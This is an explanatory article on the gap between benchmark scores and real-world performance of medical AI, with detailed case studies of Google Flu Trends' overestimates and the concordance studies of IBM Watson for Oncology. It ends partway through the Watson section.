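# Why medical AI systems that excelled on benchmarks failed in clinical use

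## What does a benchmark score tell a hospital, and what does it leave out?

Medical AI systems use patterns learned from data for tasks such as estimating the risk that a patient will deteriorate, reading scans, recommending treatments, or answering health questions in ordinary language. Developers usually test these systems first on patient records from the past or on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with agreed answers. They may then use a good result to present the system to buyers or the public. Several prominent systems did well in tests or demonstrations but then did badly, or made no measurable difference, in use.

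By February 2013, Google Flu Trends, a much-praised system that estimated the spread of flu from web searches, was predicting more than double the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported, according to *The Parable of Google Flu*. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, agreed with one hospital's panel of specialists on more than 90% of breast cancer decisions in a study cited by The Daily Dot. Yet IBM's internal documents recorded "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", according to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*. Programs that interpret medical images can reach right answers for reasons unrelated to the disease, and some benchmarks for newer models barely test image reading. *The Illusion of Readiness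 in Health AI* (2025) classes one of these benchmarks, JAMA, as solvable from the text. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but it missed two-thirds of sepsis patients when University of Michigan researchers checked it, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, identified the right conditions in 94.9% of cases when researchers tested them alone, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group, according to *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026).

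The evaluation–deployment gap is the difference between a system's score in testing and its performance in use. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) traces this gap to unstated assumptions in benchmarks, such as who will use the system and what they will do with its answers. Developers make many of these assumptions when they build the model and choose its test.

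### How a model gets its score

The simplest medical models use facts about a patient, such as age, symptoms and blood pressure, to estimate the risk of some outcome. Developers begin with training data, usually the records of past patients. Each record has a label, which is the answer the model should learn to predict, such as whether the patient developed sepsis. A fitting procedure then adjusts the model until its estimates track the labels.

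Someone has to define the labels, and the definition can be contentious. In the dispute over Epic's model, one of the Michigan researchers objected that the company defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A model that predicts billing codes well identifies the patients a hospital bills for sepsis, but doctors want to know when a patient is beginning to develop it.

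Models also pick up accidental quirks of their training records, a fault that statisticians call overfitting. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, measured how much this can inflate a score. They used data on 20,207 trauma patients to build models that predicted death within 28 days from 14 variables, ten of which were pure noise. The model built on all the patients scored 0.815 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models built on small samples scored anywhere from 0.7 to just under 1 on their own training data, so a mediocre model could look almost perfect.

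As a precaution, researchers usually hold back some of the records, train on the rest, and report the score on the held-out part. This exposes much of the overfitting. However, Collins and colleagues object to the common practice of calling the held-out records "independent", since they come from the same source as the training records. Both sets reflect the same hospitals, equipment and coding habits. Researchers who get a poor score may also be tempted to repeat the random split until they get a better one.

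Language models, by contrast, are trained mostly on large amounts of text, and testers then give them fixed questions, often from medical licensing exams. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) ask whether such questions measure the clinical ability they are supposed to represent, and report significant gaps between popular benchmarks and real clinical data. One of the group, Deborah Raji, said in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* that testers use exams because they are "just the most available medical tests out there".

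### What the accuracy measures mean

Most prediction models produce a number for each patient, and a hospital must choose the threshold at which that number triggers an alarm. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Lowering the threshold flags more people with the condition but also more people without it, so a developer can nearly always raise either figure by accepting a lower value for the other.

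The AUC, or area under the curve, summarises a model's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. For the Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan, the AUC was 0.63, which *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* describes as substantially worse than the developer had reported. Because the AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, a hospital cannot work out from it how many alarms its staff will face or how many of those alarms will be real.

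For a nurse who has just received an alarm, the useful figure is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Sensitivity and specificity do not supply it, as Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, pointed out. It depends as well on prevalence, meaning how common the condition is among the people tested:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

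Suppose that a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and that a hospital applies it to 1,000 people.

| | Half are ill | 2% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 500 | 20 |
| True alarms | 450 | 18 |
| False alarms | 50 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | about 16% |

The test is the same in both columns, but the second has so many healthy people that a 10% error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are true cases. To make half of the alarms real at 2% prevalence, the developer would have to raise specificity from 90% to about 98%. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide here, because the test classifies 900 of the 1,000 people correctly, while a program that never raised an alarm would classify 980 correctly.

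A test with a predictive value of 16% can still be useful. A flagged patient is about eight times as likely to be ill as the average patient, and if the next step is a cheap blood test, a hospital may well accept five or six false alarms for each true one. It would not accept them if the next step were surgery. Applying a figure from one population to another is risky. As Eisenberg noted in *Accuracy and predictive values in clinical decisionmaking*, most diseases are rarer among ordinary patients than among the people in studies, so published predictive values may not hold in the clinic.

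The second version of Epic's sepsis model is a real counterpart to the invented test. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) examined 31,951 hospitalisations, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.86, but the positive predictive value was 14.5%, so about six in seven flags were false. Those figures count only each patient's highest score before sepsis began. The model produces many predictions during a stay, and when the researchers counted every one, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%.

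Calibration is the measure that published tests most often omit. It describes how closely predicted risks match actual event rates. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 should have the event. AUC cannot reveal a calibration error, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer halved every predicted risk, the AUC would not change. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) tested a model of death after a heart attack on 38,642 patients whose records had not been used to build it. The model had an AUC of 0.81 and its average prediction was nearly right, but it overestimated the risk for patients it placed above 20%. Such an error matters most when doctors give a treatment only to patients above a certain risk. Riley and colleagues add that a miscalibrated model may still be clinically useful, but a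 hospital can judge that only if someone has checked the model's calibration. In the review *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, 82% of the articles that tested a score on new data reported how well it separated patients who deteriorated from those who did not, and 18% assessed calibration.

### Four claims of rising strength

All of these measures concern the match between a system's output and a recorded answer. A hospital that buys a system is usually hoping for more than that, and it helps to separate four claims:

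1. The system is accurate on stored records.
2. It is accurate on new patients in the place where staff will use it.
3. It changes clinicians' decisions for the better.
4. It improves patients' health.

The list is a shortened version of a scheme that Fryback and Thornbury devised for medical imaging in 1991. Their scheme runs from technical quality up to benefits for society. Evidence for one claim on the list does not establish the next one.

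Retrospective evaluation tests a system on records collected before the test, with no effect on care, so it can support only the claim about stored records. It is quick, cheap and useful for screening. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, thinks benchmarks can filter out really bad approaches but cannot identify good ones. *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* similarly argues that benchmarks should be used to find candidates, not to justify deployment.

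Measuring accuracy on new patients calls for prospective evaluation, which tests the system on patients as they arrive, under a plan fixed in advance. One form is the silent trial, in which staff do not see the output. External validation tests a model on patients from places or periods not used to build it, and ideally independent researchers carry it out. A study can have one of these features without the other. The Michigan study of Epic's model was an external validation, but it was retrospective because the researchers used past records.

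The main threat to accuracy at this stage is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it is applied to in practice. Patients at a second hospital may be older, its laboratory may measure things differently, and treatment may change from one year to the next. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of 45 studies on predicting sepsis and its complications after major abdominal surgery, found that only 15 had run a strictly independent test of their main model. On outside patients, one model's AUC fell from 0.892 to 0.782 and another's from 0.78 to 0.60, while a third's changed little, from 0.738 to 0.730. The third model had the lowest score of the three on its original data, so that score is a poor guide to how much a model's performance will fall elsewhere. Collins and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove a model is always valid, so each hospital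 still has to do some checking of its own.

An accurate prediction helps only if someone acts on it well. Researchers who study decisions often use an easily measured proxy, such as expert approval, in place of the outcome that matters, such as recovery. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) gave health workers at two Nigerian clinics feedback from a language model. Academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the AI-assisted plans, and their ratings alone would have made the study look like a success, but physicians who examined the same patients on site saw little or no improvement.

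Decisions that look better may still leave patients no healthier, because many illnesses clear up whatever the clinician does and others have no better treatment available. The strongest test is a randomised trial, which assigns people or sites by chance to use a system or not, so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the system. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports such a trial with 103 clinical officers in Kenya. Expert reviewers judged that officers with a language model wrote more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, but these officers' patients did not have significantly fewer treatment failures.

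Stronger claims about medical AI have far less published evidence behind them. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 173 AI products certified for sale in Europe as of March 2023. Two-thirds had at least one peer-reviewed paper behind them, but only 31% had any evidence on doctors' diagnoses, treatment, patients' health or costs, rather than accuracy alone. Only 16% of the newer studies were prospective. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* (Rudzicz, 2026) cites a count of 4,609 papers on language models in clinical medicine between January 2022 and September 2025, of which 19 were prospective randomised trials.

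A hospital need not pick the system with the highest score and then wait for a trial. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* treats success at each lower level as necessary, but not sufficient, for success above it. That is plausible if it means that a system needs some accuracy to help. But a system does not need the best score, since *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* points to systems with modest benchmark results that brought real clinical benefit.

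### Three meanings of failure

People use "failed" to mean different things when they describe medical AI systems. They may mean that a system was inaccurate in use, as the Epic Sepsis Model was at Michigan. Retraining or recalibration might fix this.

A system may also be accurate but make no difference. The alarm may come after the doctor has noticed the problem, or staff may receive so many alarms that they stop responding. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, observe that a model can stop helping even if its technical performance holds up, once clinicians change their routines and alerts no longer lead to action. A better model would not help such a hospital. However, a trial that finds no difference may have missed a small benefit. The Kenyan results were compatible with anything from a substantial fall in the odds of treatment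 failure to a slight rise.

Finally, a system may do harm. If it misses a case, it can reassure a doctor who would otherwise have looked further, and a false alarm can lead to treatment the patient did not need. Showing harm requires evidence about patients, not just bad output. Watson for Oncology's recorded faults included unsafe recommendations, but Fortune (2018) reported that no patients were harmed.

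## Why did Google Flu Trends overestimate flu after matching past seasons?

Google launched Flu Trends, a service that estimated flu from web searches, in the United States in November 2008 and later extended it to more than two dozen other countries. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already collected weekly reports from clinics on the share of visits for influenza-like illness (a fever with a cough or sore throat), but it took one to two weeks to publish the figures. Google could count searches within a day, so Flu Trends tried to estimate the CDC's figure before the CDC published it. The service did not count infections or forecast future outbreaks.

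### How Google chose the search terms

*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi et al., 2009) describes the original method. Five researchers from Google and one from the CDC counted how often people made each of 50 million of the most common US searches every week. They divided each count by the total number of searches in the same place that week, so that growth in the use of Google would not look like growth in flu. They treated each exact wording, such as "indications of flu" or "flu indications", as a separate candidate for predicting flu.

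A program then tested each candidate search separately. For each of nine US regions, the team had 128 weeks of CDC data from the flu seasons between September 2003 and March 2007. The program fitted a model to 96 of those weeks, used it to estimate flu in the other 32, and checked how closely the estimates followed the official figures. It repeated this until every week had been left out, then averaged the results across the regions. The process required 450 million models and used no prior information about which searches were related to flu.

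The team ranked the searches by score and added them together, starting from the top. The fit was best with the first 45, which were all about flu, related illnesses or their treatment. Of the next 55 searches, 19 had no connection with flu, including some about high school basketball. The fit dropped steeply after the team added the 81st search, "oscar nominations".

The final model had a single explanatory variable:

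logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

P is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the share of all searches that are for the 45 chosen queries, and ε is the error. The logit of P is the natural logarithm of P ÷ (1 − P), and using it keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%. The team estimated the constants β₀ and β₁ from 1,152 data points, one for each of 128 weeks in nine regions. After that, any rise in Q raised the estimate. If β₁ were 1, doubling Q would roughly double the estimated share of visits, whether or not the people searching were ill.

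The model's estimates closely tracked the CDC's figures for past seasons. Over the weeks used for fitting, the average correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean the two moved in perfect proportion. The team had kept 42 later weeks, from March 2007 to May 2008, out of every step of building the model, and on those weeks the average correlation was 0.97.

### What a search through millions of terms picks up

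Anyone who screens enough search terms will find some that match past flu data by luck. Suppose flu goes up or down each week for 20 weeks, and meaningless search terms go up or down at random. The chance that any one term moves the same way as flu in all 20 weeks is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

| Meaningless terms screened | Terms expected to match flu in all 20 weeks |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.000001 |
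| 1 million | about 1 |
| 50 million | about 48 |

If a researcher screened 50 million search terms that each had an even chance of being right in any given week, they would expect about 48 to be right for 20 weeks in a row. Each of those terms would still have an even chance of being wrong in week 21.

Google's terms faced a harder test because they had to fit many more weeks and all nine regions. Lucky matches would also have done badly on the held-out weeks. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, cited the held-out result as a sign that the model was not overfitted. That argument is reasonable as far as pure luck is concerned.

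Google tested the model on a winter it had held back, but that test could not rule out search terms that merely share flu's season. The 1,152 data points used to fit the model came from only four winters. Interest in school basketball also rises and falls every winter, so its correlation with flu is real and will probably hold the next winter, including the one used for testing. The correlation fails when flu arrives at another time of year. Ginsberg and colleagues describe an automatic cut-off that happened to exclude the basketball searches, although critics later wrote as if the developers had removed them by hand.

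The original model did include less obvious seasonal terms. Cook and colleagues found that 48% of its search volume concerned complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and their symptoms. Another 16% concerned related diseases such as strep throat, and 12% concerned antibiotics. Only 8% concerned the symptoms of flu itself. A model like this responds to winter illness in general, which is a good guide to flu as long as flu occurs in winter.

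### The record after launch

In spring 2009 a new flu strain, H1N1, started a pandemic outside the usual season, and Google Flu Trends missed the first wave. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google's estimates with official surveillance over ten seasons. It measured the size of each outbreak as the excess of flu-like illness over the normal level for the time of year. By that measure, Google's estimates for the first wave were 30 to 40 times too low. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate for the state peaked at 1.4%.

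The mix of search terms helps explain the miss. Cook and colleagues found that searches for "symptoms of flu" kept tracking the official figures during the pandemic, but searches for the symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia fell well short of them. In September 2009, Google released a revised model with about 160 terms, and flu symptoms now accounted for 69% of the search volume. The correlation with official figures in the first wave rose from 0.29 to 0.95, but this was not a fair test because Google had used that wave to build the revised model. In the second wave, most of which came after the release, the correlation was 0.985.

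Both models did worse at national level once they left the data that Google had fitted them to. Olson and colleagues report the fit as R², which here is the square of the correlation:

| | Original model, fitted weeks | Original model, later weeks | Revised model, fitted weeks | Revised model, later weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
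| New York City | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The revised model then began to overestimate flu. *Google Disease Trends*, Google's own account by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, reports that the model put flu-like illness at 10.56% of doctor visits for the week of 13 January 2013, against the CDC's 4.52%. The model also placed the season's peak three weeks late. This error made the news, but the overestimates had begun earlier. In *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) counted overestimates in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013.

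Google's engineers measured errors in percentage points, which made the earlier ones easy to miss. In the first week of 2012, during a mild season, the estimate was 2.86% and the official figure was 1.74%. The gap was just over one percentage point, but the estimate was about 65% too high.

Correlation also failed to reveal the overestimate. In the 2012–13 season, the national R² was 0.90, even though Google Flu Trends estimated an epidemic 2.7 times the official size. Like the AUC, a correlation stays the same if every estimate is tripled. Olson and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators also check when an epidemic starts, when it peaks and how large it is.

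### Could last week's figures do the same job?

An estimate of current flu is useful only if it improves on what health officials could already work out. Flu levels usually change gradually, so the latest official figure is a good guess at the current level, even if it is a week or two old.

A month after the Google paper appeared in print, Goel (2009) reported in *The Future is Yesterday* that a model using the two most recent weeks of CDC data predicted flu levels slightly better than searches did. Adding searches to the CDC data improved the predictions a little. He wrote that "no one seems to have asked" how the search method compared with more conventional ones.

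Lazer's group found that Google Flu Trends' estimates were off by an average of 0.486 percentage points over the period they tested, compared with 0.311 for a projection from past CDC data and the time of year. Even three-week-old CDC data gave better estimates than Google Flu Trends.

Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*, reached a similar result with better access to Google's data. Their team included Google Flu Trends staff and used the original search data. They rebuilt Google's method and refitted it before each season. The rebuilt model's average error was 20.4% of the official figure, compared with 14.3% for a model that used only two-week-old CDC data. The 20.4% figure includes an extra season, 2008–09, in which the rebuilt model did badly. Without that season, its error was about 18%, still higher than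 that of the CDC-only model.

A simple baseline is a severe test because it shows how good a score is possible without search data. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, calculated that assuming each week's flu level would be the same as the last week's gave a correlation of 0.961 with official figures between 2009 and 2015, compared with 0.875 for Google Flu Trends. The published correlations of 0.90 and 0.97 for Google Flu Trends come from earlier years and from regions, so they are not directly comparable, but they look much less remarkable given how well this rule did. The comparison slightly favours the rule, since last week's official figure is not always out in time.

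Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, also found that simply repeating the most recent official figure predicted flu better than Google Flu Trends, and took this as evidence for simple models. Castle, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, agrees that forecasts should routinely be tested against simple rules, but doubts that simplicity makes them accurate and asks whether adaptability does instead. Adaptability seems the better explanation here, because the simple rule starts afresh from every new official figure and so cannot stay wrong for long, whereas Google's revised model ran for four years without a refit.

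### Why the estimates ran high

Lazer and colleagues proposed two causes, first in *Science* and then in their follow-up. They called one "big data hubris", the assumption that a very large data set can replace ordinary measurement rather than add to it. Google's engineers left past CDC reports and the time of year out of the model. As a result, an overestimate one week made another likely the next week, and the size of the error varied with the season. Anyone with the published figures could have corrected much of this error.

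The evidence for this cause is strong, since several groups reduced the errors by adding official data. There is also direct evidence that the choice of search terms was at fault. Lampos and colleagues examined 21 weeks from December 2011 in which their rebuilt version of Google's model greatly overestimated flu. The search "rsv", the abbreviation for a different respiratory virus, contributed 24.5% of the signal on average, more than "flu symptoms" at 17.5%. Because the method adds all its terms into one total, a surge in a single search can raise the whole estimate. However, the live service may have used different terms, so the finding shows a weakness of the method but does not establish the exact cause of the public errors.

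The other proposed cause, which Lazer and colleagues call "algorithm dynamics", is that Google kept changing its search engine. In June 2011 the company reported that it had begun to suggest related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Someone who typed a general query about flu might now click on a suggested search for treatments. Flu-related searches would then rise even if no more people were ill. This is a form of distribution shift that a system's operator causes by changing its own product. Lazer (2014) writes in *Mistaken Analysis* that Google wrongly assumed a constant relationship between searches and flu while the search technology and people's use of it were changing.

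This explanation is plausible but much less certain. The June 2011 change came shortly before the long run of overestimates began, and Lazer's group found that searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the service's errors. But that is another correlation picked from a large collection of searches, the same kind of evidence that had misled Google. None of these studies compared users who saw the suggestions with users who did not, which would be a convincing test. Outsiders could not examine the live model because Google never published its list of terms. Google had a reason to withhold the list, since Copeland and colleagues report that searches for one of the terms increased immediately after a newspaper printed it in 2008.

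Google's engineers suggested that heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 flu season led worried but healthy people to search for flu. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned of this risk in the original paper. The service had a filter for sudden spikes, but Google had designed it for bursts lasting a few days, not for a surge that lasted all season.

Lazer and colleagues call this explanation tenuous because it does not account for the large proportional errors of 2011–12, before the heavy coverage, and because the revised model had performed well during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu pandemic of 2009. The first objection is stronger. Google had used data from the bird flu scare and the first months of the pandemic to build the revised model, so a good fit in those periods does not show that it would stay accurate in a new scare. News coverage may well have added to the error in January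 2013, but it cannot explain all of the overestimation.

Google's failure to update the model made the overestimate worse. In 2011 Cook and colleagues wrote that Google updated its models every year and would continue to do so. Copeland and colleagues later acknowledged that the company had not done this for the US model, because the 2009 version seemed to be working. They calculated that a version refitted on data up to 2012 would have estimated 8.21% for the week of 13 January 2013. Refitting the same method would therefore have removed about two-fifths of the excess, but the estimate would still have been far above the true 4.52%.

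### What searches could still add

Google Flu Trends did better as a supplement to official surveillance, which is how the original paper presented it. In the comparison by Lazer's group, a model that combined Google's estimates with past CDC data had an average error of 0.232 percentage points, lower than that of either source alone. Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, found that adding Google's estimates to past flu levels cut the error on new weeks by 16.0% to 52.7%.

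Yang and colleagues changed the model itself. Their method, ARGO, starts from past CDC figures and gives each search term its own weight, so that one misleading term does not distort the rest. Each week it refits to the latest two years of data and drops terms that do not improve its estimates, keeping 14 of 100 candidates on average. The table divides each method's average error by the error from assuming that flu levels are the same as last week, so a figure below 1 means the method was more accurate than that assumption.

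| Method | 2009–2015 | 2012–13 season | 2014–15 season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 1.83 | 5.03 | 0.77 |
| Past CDC data only | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Google Flu Trends plus past CDC data | 0.89 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| ARGO | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

ARGO also missed the peak of the 2012–13 season, but only by a week, compared with about four for Google Flu Trends. The evaluation was retrospective, although the researchers gave the model only the information it would have had at the time. They also warn that an abrupt change to the search engine could still make its estimates less accurate.

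The table also shows that Google's own service had improved by its last season, 2014–15, when it beat the simple rule. Google had revised the model in 2013 and again in 2014. Lazer and colleagues found that even after the 2013 revision, the service overestimated the peak of the 2013–14 season by about 30% and was not significantly better than a projection from old CDC data.

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, judge the service more kindly. They argue that critics compared it with final CDC figures, which officials do not have at the time because the CDC first publishes figures based on incomplete reports and then revises them for weeks. Even on this fairer comparison, and without the disastrous 2012–13 season, the mean squared error of Google's estimates was 2.5 times that of the CDC's first figures, though Google's estimates came out about a week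 earlier.

Kandula and Shaman then corrected Google's estimates with recent CDC data. This reduced the error by 44% in the ordinary seasons and by at least 80% in 2012–13, so a routine correction would have prevented the worst of the failure. The corrected estimates were also more accurate than a forecast from CDC data alone in the ordinary seasons, but not in 2012–13, which suggests that bad search data can still make estimates less accurate after correction.

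Google announced on 20 August 2015, in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends*, that it would stop running the Flu Trends site and pass its search data to research institutions so they could build their own models. The last published estimates were for 9 August, according to Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*. Google told MobiHealthNews, for its report *Google Flu Trends website shuts down*, that the decision did not reflect a loss of confidence in the data's accuracy.

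## Why did agreement with oncologists not show that Watson for Oncology helped?

Cancer treatment recommendations are harder to check than Google's flu estimates, which could be compared with official figures a week or two later. Good oncologists may choose different drugs for the same patient, the result may take years to appear, and nobody can know how the patient would have done on the other drug. IBM and its partner hospitals therefore judged Watson for Oncology mainly by concordance, the share of cases in which its recommendation matched the human experts' choice.

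### From a quiz show to a cancer clinic

Watson became famous in 2011, when the IBM computer beat two champions of the American television quiz Jeopardy!, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. The match tested whether a machine could interpret a clue in ordinary English, search a large store of text, and decide within seconds whether its best answer was reliable enough to give. The show's writers had settled each answer in advance, and the players learned at once whether they were right. Press coverage soon turned to medicine, and one headline quoted by Science-Based Medicine suggested that the future of health care "could be elementary with Watson".

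Oncologists' questions often have no settled answer. Reporters from the health news site STAT watched three specialists and five IBM engineers prepare Watson to advise on bladder cancer (*IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, Scientific American's reprint of STAT's 2017 investigation). The group got stuck on patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. Surgeons could remove the bladder, but the surgeon in the room said that this seldom cured such patients. "We don't have a randomized trial to support every decision," the radiation oncologist said, but the group still had to enter a recommendation.

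### How a few specialists taught the system

The specialists worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York that agreed in 2012 to train Watson. For each patient, Watson for Oncology sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". It also searched the medical literature and displayed studies beside its advice, but the advice came from the judgment of the hospital's doctors rather than from those studies. The doctors decided which facts about a patient mattered and which treatment the system should prefer. The system did not learn from whether earlier patients had lived or died.

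As a result, the evidence Watson displayed did not always fit its advice. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast cancer surgeon, told the reporters that the system sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. The supporting study it displayed was about patients whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes.

STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reported from internal IBM documents that one or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer. They used "synthetic" cases, which they had made up, instead of hospital records. In July 2017 the number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and IBM had chosen these numbers "without statistical input".

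IBM had decent reasons to use invented cases. Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT that the training had started with historical cases, but IBM found invented ones more suitable because old records may not reflect the newest standards of care. Invented cases could also cover a wider range of treatments. But invented patients have no outcomes, and the doctor who writes each case also supplies the answer, so the system can learn what that doctor would do but not whether the treatment works. Doctors may also leave out the complications that real patients have. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford researcher, said he would want evidence that the invented cases were representative.

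IBM gave customers a different impression. Its product information from February 2017 said the system compared patients with "thousands of historical cases". In 2018 John Kelly, a senior vice president, said Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results". Some buyers believed they were getting worldwide data on what worked. The head of a New Jersey hospital group thought the database included how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and which treatments had been most effective.

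Watson for Oncology gave hospitals the judgement of a small number of excellent specialists. That could still be valuable, especially to a hospital with no specialists of its own. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, defended the reliance on their judgement as "a very unapologetic bias" based on vast experience.

### What the concordance studies found

The best-known study came from Manipal Hospital in Bengaluru, India. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared the system's advice with the decisions of the hospital's tumour board, a panel of specialists who choose treatments together, in 638 breast cancer cases from 2014 to 2016. A case counted as agreement if Watson listed the board's choice as either "recommended" or "for consideration", and 93% of cases met that definition.

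The oncologists who entered the cases in the Manipal study did not know what the board had discussed, according to Healio's *IBM Watson for Oncology platform highly concordant with physician recommendations* (2016). This gave some protection against bias, because doctors who know one answer may be influenced by it when they give or classify the other. However, *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) found that seven of the nine studies it combined, including the Manipal study, either had no blinding or did not explain how it worked.

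However, one step in the Manipal study favoured agreement. The board reconsidered every case in which it had disagreed with Watson, to allow for treatments and guidelines that had appeared since its original decision. This was reasonable, but the board did not reconsider the cases in which it had agreed, so the review could turn disagreements into agreements but not the reverse. When the team first presented its results at a conference, it reported that the board had changed its decision in 63% of disagreements (Hagen, 2016, *IBM's Watson Achieves High Concordance in Tumor Board Test*). Because the review was blinded, the newer treatments or an ordinary change of mind are better explanations for these changes than Watson correcting the doctors.

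The conference figures are also hard to reconcile. Healio reports 90% agreement overall, but 79% for cancers that had not spread and 46% for those that had. An overall rate cannot be higher than both subgroup rates, so the team must have counted agreement differently for the subgroups.

Other hospitals got very different results. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of the system. The table shows some of the figures. Where the review gives the figure, the last column counts only cases in which the doctors' choice was in the "recommended" group.

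| Country | Cancer | Patients | Agreement | "Recommended" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Breast | 638 | 93% | 62% |
| China | Breast | 1,301 | 69.4% | 25.1% |
| China | Breast, metastatic | 102 | 27.5% | 17.7% |
| South Korea | Breast | 95 | 23.2% | – |
| Thailand | Breast | 126 | 59.5% | – |
| China | Colorectal | 250 | 91% | 80.8% |
| South Korea | Colorectal | 656 | 65.8% | 48.9% |
| China | Lung | 149 | 65.8% | 42.3% |
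| China | Stomach | 42 | 11.9% | – |
| China | Ovarian | 24 | 95.8% | – |

The stomach and ovarian figures come from the same study, so agreement can depend as much on the type of cancer as on the country. In Denmark, an unpublished test found agreement of about 33%, and the hospital decided not to buy the system.

The agreement rate also depends heavily on which of Watson's ratings count as agreement. Among the 1,738 patients for whom Zhou and colleagues had full data, Watson labeled the doctors' choice "recommended" in 55% of cases and "for consideration" in another 29%. A researcher could report either 55% or 84% agreement from the same data. In almost 10% of cases the doctors chose a treatment that Watson advised against, and in 6% their choice was not among its options.

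Some studies also left out cases that the system could not handle. The Chinese lung cancer study began with 182 patients and excluded 33 because Watson did not support their cases. If the researchers had counted those as failures, agreement would have been about 54% instead of 65.8%.

*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites a Thai study of 590 cases in which Watson agreed with oncologists on 81% of past cases and 80% of new ones. The score held up quite well, but it did not measure whether Watson's advice was good for patients.

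### Why agreement is a poor measure of value

A system that copied a tumour board's every decision would score 100% without giving the board any new information, although it might save time. Recommending a better treatment than the board's would lower a system's score. Somashekhar acknowledged at the conference that his team had not tried to determine "who was more right or less right".

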